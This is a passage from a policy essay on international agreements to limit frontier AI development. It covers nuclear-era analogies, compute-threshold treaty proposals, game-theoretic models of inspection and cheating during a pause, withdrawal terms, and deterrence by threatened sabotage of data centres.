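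The Baruch Plan of 1946 is one such warning. The United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working, while other countries would have had to stop before they had built any. The Soviet Union refused. One study in Hatz's review attributes this to a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent, while another also blames Cold War tension, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. The two superpowers agreed in the 1960s on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but by then each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries.

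This suggests that China would be reluctant to accept a limit on AI that froze each country at its present level. If the limit were the same for both countries, China could catch up to it while American developers waited. The United States would then have to give up some of its lead, which is probably the strongest American objection.

Rival governments have sometimes shared safety technology, as when the United States told Moscow about permissive action links, the locks on its nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when Washington shared nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing and when it failed to. According to Hatz's summary, he found that complexity and trust both mattered. A government can explain the idea of a lock without revealing a weapon, but helping another government install a complicated system requires their engineers to work together, which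 may expose each side's designs.

Ding's finding supports starting AI cooperation with simple methods, such as agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident, a subject Bucknall and colleagues also rated among the least risky. Helping the other side secure a particular frontier model would be more like working on its warhead. A few nuclear cases cannot show how much trust would be enough.

### Proposals to limit or pace the frontier

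The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the limit, but people could go on using existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. That many chips, running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

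The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit on operations ineffective. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce this restriction through interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The halt could last for decades, until researchers agree on how to make superintelligence safe. Because the political will does not exist, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building.

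The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends slowing AI development rather than halting it immediately. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance to the level of the best human experts, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause they declare their compute, admit inspectors, train only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown". Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster progress and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

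A pause also has to deter cheating for as long as it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it alone races and its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival finds out in time, it races too and the cheat gets only 1. If the probability of timely discovery is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This equals the payoff from pausing when *p* is about 0.32, so inspectors could deter cheating even if they missed two out of three attempts.

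Inspectors would have less time to discover cheating as the pause continued, however, because both countries would keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to work about twice as fast to have the same chance of catching it in time. Faster inspection costs more, and after about 19 months it would cost the two countries more than they gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start. If the two countries had equal compute, with one still six months behind, the catch-up time would start at 4.4 months and the agreement would never work.

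Gan invented the model's payoffs, so its dates are not forecasts for Plan A. The model also leaves out the risk of inspectors revealing secrets. But a long pause seems likely to become less stable as stocks of chips grow, and Plan A's pause lasts five years. Governments could limit chip production or tie the pause to verified safety research. In Gan's model, the second option extends the agreement to 25.5 months because it makes cooperation more valuable.

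The next objection is that an agreement would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and let governments disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. But sanctions on Russia's imports worked poorly, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto UN measures against themselves. Gan argues that no outside enforcer is needed, because a country that discovers cheating can restart its own development. The United States and China could credibly threaten this, but the EU and Russia are too far from the frontier for the threat to have much effect.

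Europe and Russia would also have less say. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, though other states could join. A small council could change the rules more quickly, which matters if algorithms keep improving. But European and Russian officials would have to admit inspectors on terms set by two rivals. It would be reasonable to give the Netherlands or the EU a seat in exchange for access to ASML's records. Russia would have less to offer for a seat, apart from its own compliance.

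The draft could also strengthen authoritarian governments, because it requires them to track researchers and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race could put superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer. That may be the greater danger, but the draft would still give Chinese and Russian police new reasons to watch researchers.

A government may also hesitate to sign if it cannot leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the limit. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. But a country that already had 100,000 H100s could finish three forbidden training runs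 of 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the notice period would protect other states only if inspectors stayed until it ended.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and as a last resort with strikes on data centres or power stations. Knowing this, no country would try. The three argue that the threat exists even without an agreement, because states already spy on each other and have cyber weapons.

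The threat works only if a rival can find the project, recognise its purpose and act in time. In the worked example the run lasts 33 days, or 13 with newer chips, and a saved copy of the model could survive the destruction of the data centre. A threatened government would have reasons to hide or bury its sites, which would also make inspection harder. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate with its surviving missiles, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds.

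Escalation is a greater worry, because a nuclear power might treat an attack on a large data centre as an act of war. Nobody has agreed how close to superintelligence a project must come before an attack is justified. Supporters of the idea reply that governments could state their thresholds in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Clear thresholds would help, but AI capabilities are so hard to measure that two governments could disagree about whether a project had crossed one.

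The four powers would also be unequally placed to use deterrence. The United States, China and Russia can all threaten sabotage, even though Russia has no frontier developer. The EU has no joint force for such attacks, and its members would depend on the United States to protect their data centres.

Governments could combine sabotage with inspection. If a government suspected that a rival's new data centre was training a forbidden model, it could ask for an inspection before preparing an attack. A refusal would be a warning sign, while a clean result might prevent a war over a data centre that was only running models for customers.
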